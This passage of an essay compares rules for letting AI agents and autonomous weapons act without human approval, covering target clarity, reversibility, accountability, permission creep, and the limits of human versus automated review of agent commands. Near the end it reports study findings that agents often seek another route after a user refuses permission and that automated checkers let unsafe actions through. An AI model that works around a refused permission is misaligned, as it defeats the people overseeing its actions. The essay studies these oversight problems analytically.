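A message wrongly sent to the junk folder can still cause harm, since Gmail deletes the folder's contents after 30 days and a job offer may expire sooner. But people's tolerance of spam filters suggests that a clear target isn't necessary when mistakes usually do little harm and the person affected can correct them in time.

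### Harm from hitting the right target

Suppose the inbox agent deletes only expired login codes and never misidentifies one. If someone sues its owner's company, the company may have to preserve all its messages, including the codes, which could help show who logged in on a certain night. The agent would then be wrong to delete any of the codes, even though it still identified every one correctly.

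Even when a target is lawful and correctly identified, the law of war prohibits attacking it if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, as the ICRC explains. The expected harm and the advantage can both change while the target stays the same. Civilians come and go, and destroying a radar may matter during an air raid but achieve very little a week later. The attacker must also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power. A target profile used to recognise radars contains none of this information.

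Software can do disproportionate harm too. A security agent may be certain it has found malware on a computer in an operating theatre, but restarting the computer during surgery could do more harm than the malware. Harm can also come from the rule itself, as it did when a reviewer wrongly added the police cartoon to Meta's list. If a rule wrongly targets innocent people, better recognition increases the harm because the agent misses fewer of them.

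### Clarity against reversibility

Reversibility is perhaps the most practical alternative to target clarity, because engineers can often establish it without assessing any targets. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats it as a property of the action that depends on what the tool does and how hard the result is to undo. A person's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover. The paper distinguishes changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from those that aren't, such as payments and final submissions. An agent could prepare drafts alone and ask before submitting one.

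This rule also protects against mistakes that nobody anticipated, while a target profile covers only the confusions its designers thought to test. A company that keeps deleted databases for 30 days can recover one whether the agent misread its name, a colleague mislabelled it or an attacker planted false evidence.

The two rules agree about some actions and disagree about others:

| | Easy to undo | Impossible or very hard to undo |
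|---|---|---|
| **Clear target** | Quarantining an exact copy of known malware: both rules let the agent act alone | Shooting down a missile on course to hit a ship: clarity favours acting alone, reversibility favours asking |
| **Unclear target** | Moving suspected spam to a junk folder: clarity favours asking, reversibility favours acting alone | Permanently deleting an old database that nobody seems to use: both rules require the agent to ask |

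Where the rules disagree, common practice follows clarity for the missile and reversibility for the spam, so neither rule alone explains both. The cost formula does, because a clear target makes the action more likely to be right, and an easy way to undo the action reduces the harm if it is wrong. Either may be enough to justify letting the agent act alone.

Reversibility helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A platform can restore a wrongly removed post about a demonstration, but that is too late if the author discovers the removal after the demonstration. Many small reversible mistakes can also add up to a large loss. If an agent wrongly holds 10,000 payments for an hour, the bank can release every one, but some customers will already have missed a train or a deadline.

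### Harm, urgency and accountability

A simpler rule would let the agent act alone whenever the worst plausible mistake is small. People care about the damage an agent does, and clarity and reversibility matter largely because they affect that damage. If a single error could poison a town's water, a company might sensibly require a person's approval even if the agent had never made a mistake in testing.

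Harm is hard to estimate in advance. The Windows file that McAfee's software targeted in 2010 was small and ordinary, but computers couldn't work properly without it. Ji, Zhang and colleagues found that a company also can't rely on the agent to be more careful when the stakes are high. Limits on harm work best when somebody sets them beforehand, for example by capping the value of a payment.

Urgency can justify letting an agent act alone when waiting for a person would guarantee the harm, as with an incoming missile. But people can easily create urgency by choosing a fast tool. The ICRC argues that an autonomous weapon's speed doesn't excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a slower weapon would have left time to warn civilians, the law may require the attacker to use the slower one. Similarly, a bank that fears an instant payment is fraudulent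 could hold it for an hour instead of immediately closing the account.

The argument for accountability is that people need somebody who can explain a decision, correct it and change the rule behind it. Software that accurately applies a bad rule can't do this for the people the rule harms. Safin and Balta warn that as agents act more independently, the chain of responsibility between a decision and a human becomes longer and harder to trace. A company could therefore let an agent act alone only if a named person owns its target profile and can suspend it.

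Naming a person as responsible for an agent's actions doesn't prevent mistakes. *Targeting People* (2019), a policy note by Maya Brehm for Article 36, argues that it is unfair to hold people responsible for a system they can't properly understand or control. For example, an employee who must approve 500 of an agent's account closures a day may be there mainly to take the blame for its mistakes.

### Why the ICRC combines several limits

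The ICRC combines target type with limits on where, for how long and in what situations a weapon is used, and with a requirement for supervision. If supervision isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, groups limits on autonomy into controls on the weapon, on its environment and on how people interact with it. It concludes that all three are needed together, partly because the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

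Each limit covers risks that the others miss. For example, a time limit helps when the facts change after activation, and clearing civilians from the area helps when a shot misses. Similarly, a company could let the database agent delete things only in a test environment, during office hours and while the owners are available to object.

### Treating people as profiles

Some critics think accuracy would never be enough to justify letting a machine target people. Brehm distinguishes the risk of targeting the wrong people from the moral objection to targeting anyone by algorithm. Better sensors might reduce the risk, but they wouldn't answer the objection. Human Rights Watch likewise argues in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that autonomous weapons would offend human dignity even if they never made an error.

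Human Rights Watch gives three reasons against letting machines kill people. A machine can't appreciate the value of a human life, it has no compassion that might stop it from killing, and its designers reduce people to data points long before the attack. All three concern how the machine reaches its decision, so the objection applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

These arguments apply much less strongly to freezing a bank account. The argument about the value of life is mostly irrelevant, because nobody is deciding whether to kill. The argument about compassion still partly applies, since a clerk who learned that the account held tomorrow's rent might release some of the money. A fraud score does reduce the customer to data, but she can challenge it and get her money back.

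Some of Brehm's other objections apply more directly. She argues that people need a reason they can understand for what is done to them, and that being given one helps them feel justly treated. A customer who can't find out why her bank froze her account has the same complaint. Safin and Balta cite a 2025 study by Diebel and colleagues, which found that people considered decisions left entirely to AI less fair than decisions that involved a person.

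Brehm also warns that profiles can treat groups unequally. Human Rights Watch cites tests of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from photographs. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women were above 20% in one system and above 34% in the other two. A fraud system could similarly have 99% precision overall but much lower precision for recent immigrants, whose payments abroad might look unusual. The bank would need to measure errors for each group to find out whether this was happening.

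Human clerks stereotype people too, and most customers accept that software may decline a payment. The objection therefore doesn't seem to rule out a short automatic freeze, but it does seem to require giving the customer a reason and a quick hearing with someone who can release the money. It also favours stopping the suspicious payment instead of freezing the whole account, because losing access to one payment for an hour does much less harm than losing access to a month's wages, even if the software is equally accurate in both cases.

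### Who has to prove that a target is innocent?

Moyes, writing for Article 36, argues that giving a weapon an additional profile of things it must not hit, such as ambulances, can weaken the protection of civilians. The law of war presumes that an object is civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a weapon spares only objects that match a protected profile, civilians have to make themselves recognisable, and the weapon may attack those who don't.

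Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and dust or darkness can hide their markings. Fighters who learn that the weapon won't attack vehicles marked with a red cross will also have a reason to paint one on their trucks. Moyes adds that commanders might use the weapon in more places, and so carry out more attacks, because it seems safer.

He is less worried about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because few kinds of protected object appear there and they are fairly easy to recognise. But the crew must not use the feature as a reason to leave the system on continuously or supervise it less.

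Companies face a similar choice with software agents. A company could give the database agent an allowlist of databases it may delete. If somebody forgets to list an unused database, it stays and wastes a little storage. Or the company could tell the agent to delete every idle database unless its owner has tagged it "keep". An owner on parental leave might then lose hers because she didn't see the request to tag it. Under the tagging rule, the agent would take a missing reply as permission to delete, much as the Gettysburg crew mistook one for evidence of hostility.

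Requiring approval in advance is reasonable for some systems, for example a computer that controls a chemical plant. It needs only a few programs, so blocking everything else rarely stops anything useful, and an engineer can approve a new program before installing it. The same rule would be unreasonable for an online shop because it would block the many honest AI agents that have no recognised signature.

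Lists of protected objects can still serve as a backup, but Moyes suggests that operators shouldn't count on the lists working when estimating the harm to civilians. A company could follow the same principle by testing its target profile with the exceptions switched off and granting permission only if the profile is still accurate enough.

### How permissions widen

An agent's record of deleting 600 expired login codes without a mistake provides almost no evidence about how well it would handle newsletters. But the record will make the agent seem trustworthy, and its owner may be tempted to let it delete newsletters as well. Likewise, people who first accepted a weapon or a surveillance system for very clear targets may come to trust it with less clear ones.

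The ICRC reports that armed forces are using autonomous weapons against more kinds of targets and in more situations. Its example is loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. Harpy, an early model, attacked radars. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used armed drones, including a loitering munition called Kargu-2, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. The panel's report doesn't make clear whether any of these weapons chose their own targets. The ICRC is campaigning for a treaty and doesn't measure the trend, so its paper is better evidence of the trend's direction than of its scale. Human oversight may be loosening too. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo "apparently removed" a requirement for appropriate human judgement.

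The dispute over Apple's 2021 plan to scan photographs was largely about whether the search would expand to other targets. Apple intended to look only for known child-abuse images and estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. More than 90 civil society groups still urged it to drop the plan, partly because governments could demand that it search for other images they disliked. The software compared photographs with a list of image fingerprints, so it could have searched for political images just as easily if somebody had added their fingerprints to the list.

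Apple replied that it would refuse such demands and use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. That would have made it harder for one government to change the list secretly, but no harder to change the law. In 2023, after abandoning the plan, Apple itself argued that scanning for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance.

Nobody can know whether Apple's system would have been extended to other targets, but a British one was. In 2004 the telecoms company BT introduced Cleanfeed to block web pages containing child-abuse images. In 2011 the High Court in London ordered BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge noted that BT already had the means to do it. The new target was easy to identify, but very different from the one that had justified building the system.

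Users widen permissions as well. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands. It found that 5% allowed any command, while another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A user who is tired of approving one harmless script can stop the prompts by approving every script, including ones not yet written. Auto mode now ignores permissions this broad.

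Permissions can also be narrowed, as they were for anti-personnel mines and Meta's automatic filters. An expiry date makes this easier because someone then has to justify renewing the permission. Each new class of target should need its own test, even if the agent and its tools haven't changed.

### Is human review any better?

Someone who favours more autonomy can reply that sending doubtful cases to a person doesn't make those cases safer. Anthropic's test with paid testers supports this. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% with auto mode alone to only 89.6%.

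Studies of working users point to similar problems. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts. In 31 cases, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

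Other evidence is less favourable to automatic review. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action let through about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 46% for the model reviewer, a gap that could be due to chance. The commands in Anthropic's test were also clearly dangerous, so the right answers were fairly easy to identify. When Ji, Li and colleagues tested an earlier version of the checker with similar-looking targets, it let through most of the unsafe actions. They didn't test people on the same tasks, so it isn't clear that a person would have done worse.

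Even if people are poor reviewers, the agent shouldn't necessarily act alone on an unclear target. It can do nothing, gather more evidence, or take a step that is easier to undo, such as briefly holding a payment.

Review could also be much better than a stream of approval prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether they could recover from the action they are about to approve. It also found that agents often look for another route after a user refuses permission, so a refusal should cover the goal as well as the command. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Some plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan. An engineer who spends an hour examining the target profile for test databases will probably catch more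 mistakes than one who approves 2,000 deletions one at a time.
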